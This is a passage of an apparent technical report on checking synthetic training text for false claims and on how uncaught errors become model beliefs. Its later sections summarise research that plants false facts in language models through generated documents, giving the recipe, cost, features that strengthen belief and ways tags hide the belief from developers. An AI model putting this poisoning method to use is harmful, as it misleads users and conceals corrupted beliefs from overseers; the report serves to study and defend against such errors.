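A threshold on the number of flags works better for long documents. In the worked case, an entirely true document would get 50 flags on average, and one with 25 false claims would get 67.5. If flags were independent, rejecting documents with more than 60 would discard about 6% of the entirely true documents and 85% of those with 25 false claims. A document with 20 claims would get 2 flags on average if every claim is true and 2.7 if one is false, so no threshold separates the two cases well.

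The threshold also has to suit the type of text. In the test by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the same verifier setting flagged 50% of claims in answers to questions and 34% in summaries. A threshold based on summaries would reject too many question-and-answer documents.

A single false claim can be enough to reject a document. If an article analyzes the causes and effects of a fine that was never imposed, correcting one sentence won't fix it.

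### Adding a second verifier

Suppose a second verifier checks the 432.5 claims that passed in the worked case. If it also catches 80% of false claims, and its errors are independent of the first verifier's, it will miss one of the five remaining false claims, and the false share will fall to about 0.3%. But if it wrongly flags 10% of true claims, it will also flag about 43 more of them.

If the second verifier misses 60% of the false claims that the first one missed, three get through, and the false share is about 0.8%. This is probably more realistic, because models share many errors. Using different kinds of judges may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two kinds tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

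Masimov and colleagues tested a second verifier, GPT-5.4, on 300 accepted claims. It disputed 11, and the doctor found that 3 of those claims were wrong. The doctor also checked 89 of the 289 undisputed claims and found 2 errors, which suggests about 6.5 errors among all 289. The second verifier therefore missed roughly two thirds of the errors the first had accepted, though this estimate rests on only five errors.

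The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the 606 rejected claims. It rejected 234 of the 284 real errors, but only 113 of the 235 claims that the first verifier had rejected by mistake. Requiring both verifiers to reject a claim would raise the share of rejections that are correct from 47% to 61%, but would let 50 real errors through. This second check could prevent some harmful repairs, and it is relatively cheap because it covers only the flagged claims.

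### Auditing a sample by hand

People can check a random sample of the claims that pass to estimate how many errors remain. If the true error rate is $q$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random claims is $(1-q)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below $q$ after finding none, a developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

An upper limit of 1% on the error rate requires a sample of 299 claims with no errors, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The size of the corpus makes almost no difference to these numbers. If the sample contains errors, the limit is higher. In the worked case, where 1.2% of passed claims are false, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 12 errors and support an upper limit of about 1.9%. Checking those 1,000 claims would take about 67 hours at four minutes per claim, the pace of Seo and colleagues' manual review.

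The claims should come from many documents, since errors in the same document may share a cause. Like the doctor, auditors should work without seeing the verifier's verdicts, which could influence them. A separate sample of flagged and repaired claims would show how many true claims the process damages.

A developer can audit suspicious claims more heavily as long as the final estimate corrects for it. The doctor reviewed all 11 disputed claims but only 89 of the other 289. Simply counting 5 errors in 100 claims would overstate the error rate, so the researchers weighted each group by its share of the 300:

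$$\frac{289}{300} \times \frac{2}{89} + \frac{11}{300} \times \frac{3}{11} \approx 3.2\%$$

### Finding errors that repeat across documents

A generator that has learned a false claim can repeat it in thousands of documents, and a random audit can easily miss it. If a false claim appears 10,000 times among 100 million claims, a random sample of 1,000 claims has about a 90% chance of missing it. Consistent repetition also tends to strengthen a model's belief in a claim, as a later section explains.

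Audits should therefore group matching claims from different documents and check the most frequent ones first. Masimov and colleagues grouped claims on a small scale, within each question, and reduced 606 flagged claims to 160 distinct ones. Their matching program never grouped two claims with different numbers, although a similarity score alone might have. A larger system would also have to match names and dates, and keep claims apart if only one contains "not".

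Once claims are grouped, one careful check can cover thousands of copies. A mistaken verdict would also affect every copy, so verdicts on large groups need stronger evidence and perhaps a human reviewer. If the claim is false, the developer should remove the copies and look for the cause, which may be a bad source passage, a prompt, or something the generator has memorized.

Grouping can also reveal disagreements, such as 9,000 documents that date the fine to March and 200 that date it to May. The majority may still be wrong. If every document contains the same error, there is no disagreement to find, and detecting the error takes outside evidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models, that a shared error leaves no contradiction to detect if it is internally consistent.

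### Cost and what to check first

Masimov and colleagues spent about 1.65 cents to write, check and correct each answer, or about 0.2 cents per claim. At that rate, a document with 500 claims would cost about $1.07, and a million such documents would cost over $1 million. A small specialized verifier is much cheaper. At the price reported for FaithLens, the verdicts for 500 claims would cost about 4 cents, not counting the search for evidence.

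Checks that need little computation should usually run first. A program can test arithmetic, links and quotations before a model reads the text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this order to screen source text for passwords, personal data and toxic language. But an early check with many false flags can reject good text before a more accurate check runs. In their test, the password check rejected all 184 samples, including a batch that was meant to be clean.

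After the quick checks, a developer could rank claims by how often they appear, how likely they are to be false and how much harm they could do. The developer should check an accusation against a living person before the color of a building. They should also check facts that later statements depend on early, because one correction may change several sentences.

Past errors can show where to look for new ones. Of the 59 distinct false claims in the heart disease test, 42% had a wrong number, and 24% had a problem such as changing "should be considered" to "is recommended". Only 10% attributed something to a part of the guidelines that didn't contain it. Other subjects will have different patterns, so a developer should tally the errors found in audits of their own corpus.

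Human reviewers can use agreement between searches to decide which flags to check first. Of the claims that the verifier rejected under all four search settings, 56% were actually false, compared with 26% of those it rejected under only one.

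## Whether checked training text makes models more accurate

Removing false claims makes a corpus more accurate, but a model trained on it won't necessarily make fewer false statements. The model also learns from the text how much detail to give and when to refuse, and filtering can change both. The most direct test would be to train one model on a set of synthetic documents and another on a checked version of the same set. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* comes close, although it finetunes existing models on short texts instead of pretraining new ones.

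### Filtering by evidence and by a model's internal states

The researchers used three chat models with about 7 billion parameters each: Mistral, Llama 2 and Gemma. They finetuned each one separately on biographies, plots of books and films, and descriptions of medical terms, and prepared the training text as follows:

1. Take either a Wikipedia text on each subject or ten texts that the model itself wrote about it from memory.
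2. Split the text into atomic claims.
3. Filter the claims. The outside filter uses MiniCheck, the small verifier described earlier, to compare each claim with the Wikipedia article. The alternative is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers a model computes internally while processing a claim and predicts whether the claim is supported. The researchers trained the probes on separate subjects, with MiniCheck's verdicts as labels.
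4. Keep the same number of claims under each condition and have another model merge them into a paragraph. If no claims are left, use a refusal as the training text.

The finetuned models then wrote about subjects that weren't in their finetuning data, and MiniCheck scored the results against Wikipedia. The table gives factual precision in percent, counting unverifiable claims as failures. The researchers assumed that Wikipedia's claims were correct, so they didn't apply an outside filter to the plain Wikipedia text.

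| Model and subject | Before finetuning | Wikipedia text | Wikipedia text, probe | Generated text, random claims | Generated text, outside filter | Generated text, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, biographies | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| Gemma, biographies | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 31.6 | 32.9 | – | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Mistral, plots | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
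| Gemma, plots | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2, plots | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Mistral, medical | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Gemma, medical | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2, medical | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

(The missing value is a case where the probe rejected every claim.)

Filtering generated text for truth helped in all nine cases. The outside filter beat a random selection of the same number of claims by 7 to 20 points. This is good evidence that checking text can improve a model, because the two conditions differ mainly in which claims they keep.

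The most accurate training text didn't produce the most accurate models. Models trained on generated text with the outside filter were more accurate every time than those trained on Wikipedia text. Models trained on text filtered by the probe were more accurate still every time, though once by only 0.1 points. According to MiniCheck, only 64% to 86% of the claims the probe kept were supported, compared with 100% of those the outside filter kept, by definition.

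The true figure for the probe is probably higher, since MiniCheck makes mistakes. For example, MiniCheck rejected the claim "Von Raumer died", about a geologist born in the eighteenth century, while the probe kept it. The probe also kept some false claims, such as one that George Washington's mother remarried.

Part of the improvement came from Mistral writing less. Its biographies contained about 63 claims each before finetuning and 10.5 after finetuning on probe-filtered text, when it also refused 29% of requests. The number of supported claims in a typical biography therefore fell from about 19 to 8. Training on randomly chosen claims, with no filtering for truth, raised precision from 29.6% to 53.4%, about half of the total gain.

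The probe also favored shorter and vaguer claims. One finetuned model wrote, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work," which has perfect precision but is useless. Two people rated 100 of Mistral's biographies and found only 37% solid and detailed.

Finetuning also seems to have taught the models to be more cautious in general. Mistral reached 68.6% on biographies after training on probe-filtered plots, which contain few facts about the people in the test, but it refused 44.5% of the requests.

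On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, the probe lost its advantage. Mistral got 68.3% right before finetuning, 72.9% after training on generated answers with the outside filter, and 71.0% with the probe. Training on the correct reference answers lowered its score to 44.2%.

### Why true facts can teach a model to guess

The researchers think reference text gave poor results because it contains facts the models hadn't learned. Suppose a model knows nothing about Arden Bank, and a developer finetunes it to answer "March 2024" when asked for the date of the bank's fine. The model may memorize the date, but it may also learn to give a specific answer whenever it doesn't know. It would then invent dates for other banks' fines.

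In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea, which was already a common conjecture, on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then finetuned the model on datasets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

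The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions had fallen. A simple equation fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{K}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{U}{N}$$

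Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $K$ and $U$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. If half of the examples are unknown, learning them all lowers accuracy by about 4 points. Measured accuracy for that mixture fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Accuracy also fell on facts that the model had previously recalled every time. When all the training facts were unknown, it was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that weren't in the training set.

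Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline. The model then answered 56% to 59% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, whether or not training stopped early.

The experiment gives strong evidence that unfamiliar facts can do harm, but guessing may not be the only cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after learning a new fact, a model becomes more likely to give that answer even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model taught about the Arden Bank fine might start giving "March 2024" as the date of other events.

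*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested the explanation by checking whether the probe helped more with rare subjects. It generally did, but the difference was sometimes very small. When Mistral trained on Wikipedia plots, the probe's advantage over unfiltered text was 31 points for the rarest quarter of subjects and 30 for the most common quarter.

The training schedule is another possible explanation. The researchers had ten generated texts per subject but only one from Wikipedia, so they trained on the Wikipedia text for ten times as many steps. If unfamiliar facts harm a model mostly after many passes, as Gekhman and colleagues found, the Wikipedia text might have done better with fewer passes.

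### Limits of the finetuning result

MiniCheck filtered the text, supplied the labels for the probes and scored the finished models. On biographies, its labels matched human labels 83% of the time. If it tends to accept a certain kind of false claim, both filters would favor those claims and the final scoring would count them as correct. This could inflate the lead of filtered text over plain Wikipedia text. But generated text with claims chosen at random rather than by MiniCheck still beat Wikipedia text in six of the nine cases, so shared errors can't explain the whole result.

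The three chat models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are small by current standards. A newer model has probably learned more of the facts in Wikipedia, so fewer of them would be unfamiliar to it. PaLM 2-S is even older, and its test used answers of only a few words.

The biggest problem with applying these results to synthetic documents is that finetuning differs from pretraining. At the start of pretraining, every fact is unfamiliar to the model, so a rule against unfamiliar facts would exclude the whole corpus, and a probe would have no knowledge to detect. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that finetuning mainly teaches them to use those facts.

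A developer preparing a small finetuning set therefore has reason to avoid facts the model hasn't learned, or to pair them with "I don't know". Pretraining documents are meant largely to teach new facts, and the developer needs outside evidence to check them. Continued pretraining falls between these cases, and neither study tested it.

### How accurate SYNTH-trained models are

SYNTH, the corpus of questions and answers written from Wikipedia passages, gives some evidence about pretraining. Its developers asked models "What do you know about...?" for 500 subjects in the corpus. Another model split each answer into claims and compared the claims with the subject's Wikipedia article. The table includes a mixture-of-experts model, which has 13 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token.

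| Model | Precision, unverifiable claims excluded | Precision, unverifiable claims counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH-trained, 600 million parameters | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3, 600 million | 65.7% | 31.6% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH-trained mixture model | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE, a mixture model of similar active size | 82.6% | 33.4% |

The small SYNTH model did well for its size, and it trained on far less text than the three models from other developers. *It's All Training* says the SYNTH models lead on both measures at every size, but the table doesn't support this for the mixture model, because OLMoE had slightly higher precision when unverifiable claims were excluded. That difference was smaller than the margin of error.

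The test also favors SYNTH, because the subjects come from SYNTH's source articles and the checker used those articles as evidence. If a Wikipedia article contains an error, the checker marks the error as correct when a model repeats it.

The developers then asked the models about 600 subjects outside the corpus. Precision for the SYNTH mixture model fell from 82% to 62%, with unverifiable claims excluded. The model declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for subjects in the corpus. OLMoE, which was trained on web text, declined 7% of the time and had 81% precision. Its training data probably covered many of these subjects.

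The high refusal rate is useful, and SYNTH's many examples of refusals and hedges probably contributed to it. But when the SYNTH model did answer, 38% of its verifiable claims were wrong. Training on text grounded in reliable sources didn't stop it from inventing things about subjects it hadn't learned.

When symbols marking steps as certain dominated the mixture model's reasoning trace, an average of 50% of the claims in the answer were supported, compared with 41% when symbols marking steps as uncertain dominated. The symbols can therefore help a user spot poorly supported answers, but the difference is too small to rely on them alone.

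These comparisons can't isolate the effect of accurate training text because SYNTH, Qwen3 and OLMoE differ in design, amount of training, subjects covered and later finetuning. For a more controlled comparison, the developers trained two models of the same 600-million-parameter design, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, then briefly finetuned both to answer questions. The SYNTH model beat them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

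Better accuracy in the training text can't explain the SYNTH model's lead over the Wikipedia model, since most of SYNTH's facts come from Wikipedia. The likely causes are the question-and-answer format, the repetition of facts in different wording and the narrower choice of subjects. Testing the effect of checking would require comparing models trained on two versions of SYNTH, one with the unsupported answers removed.

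SYNTH's developers also used their method to teach the small model about telecommunications. They generated about 460 million tokens from technical standards and Wikipedia articles. Training on this text raised the model's factual score on the standards from 21.5% to 38.8%. So further training on specialist facts can make a model more accurate about them, at least when the text presents each fact in several ways. The reported tests cover only telecommunications, so they don't show whether the model became less accurate on other subjects.

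### What happens without SynPro's faithfulness reward

SynPro, which rewards a generator for staying close to its source, allows a more direct comparison. Its developers trained a 400-million-parameter model on 0.8 billion tokens of real text plus rewrites from different generators, then measured average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Training text | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|
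| The same real text, repeated | 46.8% |
| Real text and rewrites, untrained generator | 48.5% |
| Real text and rewrites, no faithfulness reward | 48.5% |
| Real text and rewrites, full SynPro | 50.3% |
| New real text, without repetition | 51.2% |

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* reports how much of the gap between training on repeated real text and training on new real text each method closes. Full SynPro closed 79% of the gap, compared with 39% without the faithfulness reward.

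The faithfulness reward helped, but the benchmarks mostly test common sense, language and school science. About 40% of the total drop in accuracy when it was removed came from one commonsense test, where accuracy fell from 38.8% to 32.0%. On two of the three science tests, the model trained without the reward did slightly better. The reward also limits changes in length and layout, so some of its benefit may be unrelated to facts. Removing the reward for writing quality lowered accuracy more than removing the faithfulness reward did.

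Adding the untrained generator's rewrites still worked better than repeating the real text, even though SynPro's judge rated only about a third of the question-and-answer rewrites faithful. A passage with a wrong date can teach grammar and ordinary reasoning as well as a correct one, and scores on these benchmarks would barely reflect the error. The same may be true of the faulty math rewrites that Niklaus and colleagues audited.

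### What strict filters throw away

Code is well suited to studying filtering because a program can run each solution against tests. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025), in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, had a language model write programming problems, solutions and tests. They kept the solutions that passed and used 70,000 of them, along with other data, to finetune a 7-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the finetuned model solved new problems on its first attempt.

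Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one improved the model by 3 percentage points. Requiring three or four made it worse, because the stricter filter removed more of the hard problems. In a separate comparison, a model trained on mostly harder problems beat one trained on mostly easier ones by 6 points.

Accepting solutions that passed 60% to 80% of their tests generally worked better than requiring 100%, but the benefit depended on good tests. On one difficult benchmark, relaxing the threshold raised the score by about 1 point when the tests covered unusual cases and lowered it by half a point when they were basic.

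Many of the rejected solutions were probably correct. Junior programmers wrote their own tests for a sample of Python solutions, and 49% of the solutions that had failed the machine-written tests passed the programmers' tests. Reviewers judged only 21% of the machine-written test sets to be both correct and complete.

Gureja and colleagues found that correctness still mattered. They took about 41,000 problems, each with one solution that passed and one that failed. The model trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher than the one trained on the failing solutions. Both models trained on the same problems, so the difference came from the solutions, not the difficulty of the problems. But Gureja and colleagues also cite another group's comparison in which filtering with machine-written tests brought no improvement.

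A strict filter for prose could have a similar effect, because it would remove more of the claims that are hard to verify, leaving the corpus more accurate but also simpler. A developer can check for this by comparing the subjects, dates and difficulty of documents before and after filtering.

The relaxed threshold is harder to apply to prose than to code. A program that fails one test in five may still use a sound method, and the test itself may be wrong. But if an article gets one date in five wrong, that date is still false even though the other four are correct. For prose, it makes more sense to remove or repair the false claims and keep the document.

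### When an imperfect verifier is good enough

Models trained on the output of other models can get worse with each generation, a problem called model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when an imperfect verifier can prevent a decline. They studied a simple case in which a generator sorts examples into two classes and a new model trains on the labels that pass the verifier. Training succeeds if

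$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

Here $p$ is the share of labels that are wrong, $\psi$ is the share of wrong labels that the verifier passes (its miss rate), and $\phi$ is the share of correct labels that it passes. Rearranging gives

$$p\,\psi < (1-p)\,\phi$$

The left side is the share of all labels that are wrong and pass the verifier, and the right side is the share that are correct and pass. So more correct labels than wrong ones have to pass. Without a verifier, this holds if fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With a verifier that misses 20% of wrong labels and flags 10% of correct ones, it holds if fewer than 82% are wrong.

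With unlimited data, the new model becomes as accurate as possible if the condition holds, and learns the labels backwards if wrong labels outnumber correct ones. In real training, the change is more gradual. In one experiment, a model learned to compute eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe a matrix. A new model trained on 10 million of its unverified answers did worse than the original. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the original when the verifier passed every correct answer and roughly half of the wrong ones.

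Feng and colleagues also tested news summaries written by Llama 2. Selecting summaries with Llama 3, which writes better ones, worked about as well as choosing at random. Selecting those to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability worked better, so a stronger model isn't always a better filter. But this experiment scored summaries by their word overlap with human-written ones, so it didn't test whether they were true.

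The condition is easy to meet for a whole corpus, since most claims in synthetic documents are correct, but it can fail for individual facts. If a generator has learned the wrong date for the Arden Bank fine, it may repeat that date in every document about the bank. The wrong date would then outnumber the correct one, however accurate the rest of the corpus is, and a verifier that has learned the same error won't catch it.

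These experiments cover one round of training on generated data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes many rounds using linear regression, a simple statistical model. Each round adds more of the verifier's knowledge and the influence of the original data fades, so over time the trained model moves toward what the verifier treats as correct. A good verifier can therefore produce lasting improvement, but a strongly biased one makes the model worse.

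## How missed errors become model beliefs

A false claim that passes every check goes into training like any other sentence. The model may only learn to repeat the claim when asked about it directly, or it may come to believe it, meaning that it tends to answer, reason and act as if the claim were true. Researchers mostly study this by planting false claims, so they know exactly what the model was trained on.

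One way to plant a claim is synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all treat the claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a chat model with 70 billion parameters. They did this in four steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the false fact is true, including background and consequences.
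2. Have a model list suitable kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents, write them, and revise each one.
3. Mix 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the finetuned model tends to bring up the planted fact in unrelated answers.
4. Train the model on the mixture with the usual next-word objective.

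Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact. For comparison, the researchers tried to plant the facts with a persuasive system prompt (instructions a model reads before a conversation) and with AlphaEdit, a method that changes selected parameters directly.

### How deep the planted beliefs went

Three tests measured whether the models applied a planted fact beyond direct questions about it. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false temperature, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either. System prompts and synthetic documents both changed the answers, while AlphaEdit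 mostly failed to. A planted law of gravity even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The researchers then told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the planted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Models with a system prompt often gave the fact up, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model.

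Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched positions while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. One answer included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

Finally, the researchers trained probes on the models' internal numbers to separate true statements from false ones. An ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, mostly classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 planted false facts, 20 planted true ones, and 20 facts the researchers left alone. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one.

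The results depended on how plausible the false fact was:

| Class of false fact | Example | Belief under questioning and challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Strong, but the original model often found these claims plausible too | Detected none |
| Event before the training data ends | Golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Strong | Detected 2 of 5 |
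| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Strong | Detected them |
| Egregious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Weaker and less consistent | Detected them |

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text. A model may believe a planted fact even when a probe detects it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have detected traces of this difference.

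Slocum and colleagues found that the probability of the original model giving the false answer partly predicted whether it would learn the false fact in training. A verifier that relies on its memory is also more likely to pass a claim it finds plausible, so the errors it is most likely to miss are probably among the easiest for a model to learn.

Across several model families with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in false claims stayed the same or grew stronger as model size increased.

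### Repetition, variety and consistency

The models usually began to believe the errors after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, they firmly believed the subtle errors and the false events from before the cutoff, at least when asked directly. Belief in the egregious errors kept growing with more documents.

For the more plausible claims, repeating a much smaller set of these documents worked about as well, as long as the number of training steps stayed the same. But for one egregiously false claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered belief from 80% to 50%.

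The model applied a false fact more widely when the training texts were varied. When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of the original description, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but it was much less likely to use the fact in related tasks. Developers of synthetic corpora often want variety too, and may rewrite a page in several formats, as FinePhrase does. If the page contains an error, this may help a model learn the error more thoroughly.

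Slocum and colleagues tested which features of a document matter by starting with poor documents that contradicted the planted story in places, referred to the false fact vaguely, and contained unfilled placeholders for names. A model then revised the documents with different goals. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly substantially strengthened the trained model's belief, while making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

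The apparent credibility of the documents had little effect on belief. Belief stayed about the same when the researchers replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones or believable invented ones, or removed them. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

Removing an invented citation but keeping the false claim it supported would therefore probably do little to stop a model from learning the claim. A revision step that makes documents more coherent could even strengthen the model's belief in any errors that remain. However, each version of the experiment changed all the documents in the same way, so the experiment didn't test which documents a model would believe if credible ones contradicted less credible ones.

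### Labeling text as false

A developer could add a warning to doubtful text instead of deleting it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by starting every document with a sentence stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also summarized the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue.

Both warnings weakened the models' belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label, which called each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better. The models could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized that the documents were false, but they didn't apply this ability to what they learned in training.

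Slocum and colleagues found one method that did prevent belief. They trained the model on chats in which a system prompt listed the false facts and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt, the model no longer believed the facts. They suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays without affecting its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents reduced belief but didn't always prevent it.

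Marking doubtful text instead of removing it is therefore quite risky. Suppose a verifier finds no evidence for the $12 million Arden Bank fine, and the developer keeps the article under the heading "This document contains unverified claims". The amount is plausible, and warnings did little to stop models from believing plausible claims. Deleting the amount or making the sentence vaguer would be safer.

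A correction next to the claim might work better than a general warning, because the model would also read the correct amount. A model that had seen reliability labels throughout pretraining might also learn to use them. The experiment tested neither idea, since it added labels at the top of documents and finetuned a finished chat model.

Tagging synthetic documents can also make a false belief harder to notice. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a short tag but did not train the model to predict the tag. The model then brought up the planted subject less often in unrelated conversations, but it still believed the false fact. A developer who only looked for unprompted mentions of the error could miss the belief.

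### When a corpus contains both versions

The planted documents all agreed with one another, but a real corpus may contain both the true and the false version of a fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of each. For each of 52 subjects, they paired the correct answer with a credible wrong one, such as the cheetah and the tiger for the fastest animal. They wrote the answers into many kinds of text, including news, forum posts and encyclopedia entries. They then continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on these texts alone.

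To measure which version a model preferred, they compared the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^{+}$ is the correct answer and $y^{-}$ is the false one. A negative value means that the model prefers the false answer. The researchers also classified the answers that the models wrote:

| Share of training examples that were false | Share of answers that were false |
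|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of the answers were usually ambiguous, whatever the share of false examples. False training text therefore replaced correct answers with false ones without making the models noticeably less decisive. A model's preference often stayed the same for a long period and then changed suddenly. When all the examples were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens.

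The models had an advantage in this test because they had already learned most of the correct answers in pretraining. A model would not have this advantage on a subject missing from its pretraining data.

The share of false statements about each fact matters more to a developer than the corpus's overall error rate. Obscure facts are most at risk of being learned wrong, because everything the corpus contains about them may come from a single source passage.

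Churina and colleagues also found that beliefs about concrete, widely known facts shifted more than beliefs about specialized or time-specific ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that egregious errors are hard to plant. A false law of gravity may be harder to plant because it contradicts much of what a model has learned about physics, while calling the tiger the fastest animal contradicts little else.

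### Random errors and consistent ones

Accidental errors may also be inconsistent with one another. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this makes them harder to learn by training small models from scratch on 5,000 math problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

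The score compares the correct solution with every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced:

$$s = \frac{p_{+}}{p_{+} + p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}$$

Here $p_{+}$ is the probability the model gives to the correct solution, and $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible wrong ones.

A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%. The largest model in the main test, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against consistent ones. It therefore somewhat favored the truth over scattered errors but not over a consistent false rule. (Krestnikov attributes the scores slightly below 50% to the false solutions being a little shorter, which makes them more probable.)

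The three smaller models showed no preference for the truth, even when the errors were random. In a later test, models with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters scored about 5 points above 50% in one condition, but about 7 points below 50% when the errors in the training text instead followed a pattern that the models could learn. However, models of every size preferred the correct version to one consistent false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution.

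Scattered errors are also weaker because they split probability among many wrong answers, an effect the score omits by design. Suppose 100 documents mention the Arden Bank fine. Fifty correctly date it to March, and the rest are spread evenly over the other eleven months. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives March a probability of 50% and every other month about 4.5%. It is always right if it picks the most probable month, but wrong half the time if it samples from these probabilities. If all 50 false documents said May instead, March and May would each have a probability of 50%.

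Krestnikov's models trained on mathematics, where the correct solution can be worked out from the question. A model can't work out from a question about the Arden Bank fine that the answer is March. The preference for truth over random errors may therefore be weaker for historical facts, but the correct answer should still have an advantage because random errors are split among many different answers.

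### Direct answers and decisions

A model that gives a false answer may not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested this with a game called Guess the Capital. They trained models on 1,000 false statements for each targeted country, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matching models on true statements for comparison.

In each round of the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cards. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four listed cities. Each card has its own pattern of seven answers, which would all be correct if that card were the capital. The program picks the card whose pattern matches the most of the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer can't change the choice.

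In the direct tests, the researchers gave a model the start of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the true or the false capital. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. "True" and "false" refer to the statements used in training.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests, false training | False capital chosen in game, true → false training | Game accuracy, true → false training |
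|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
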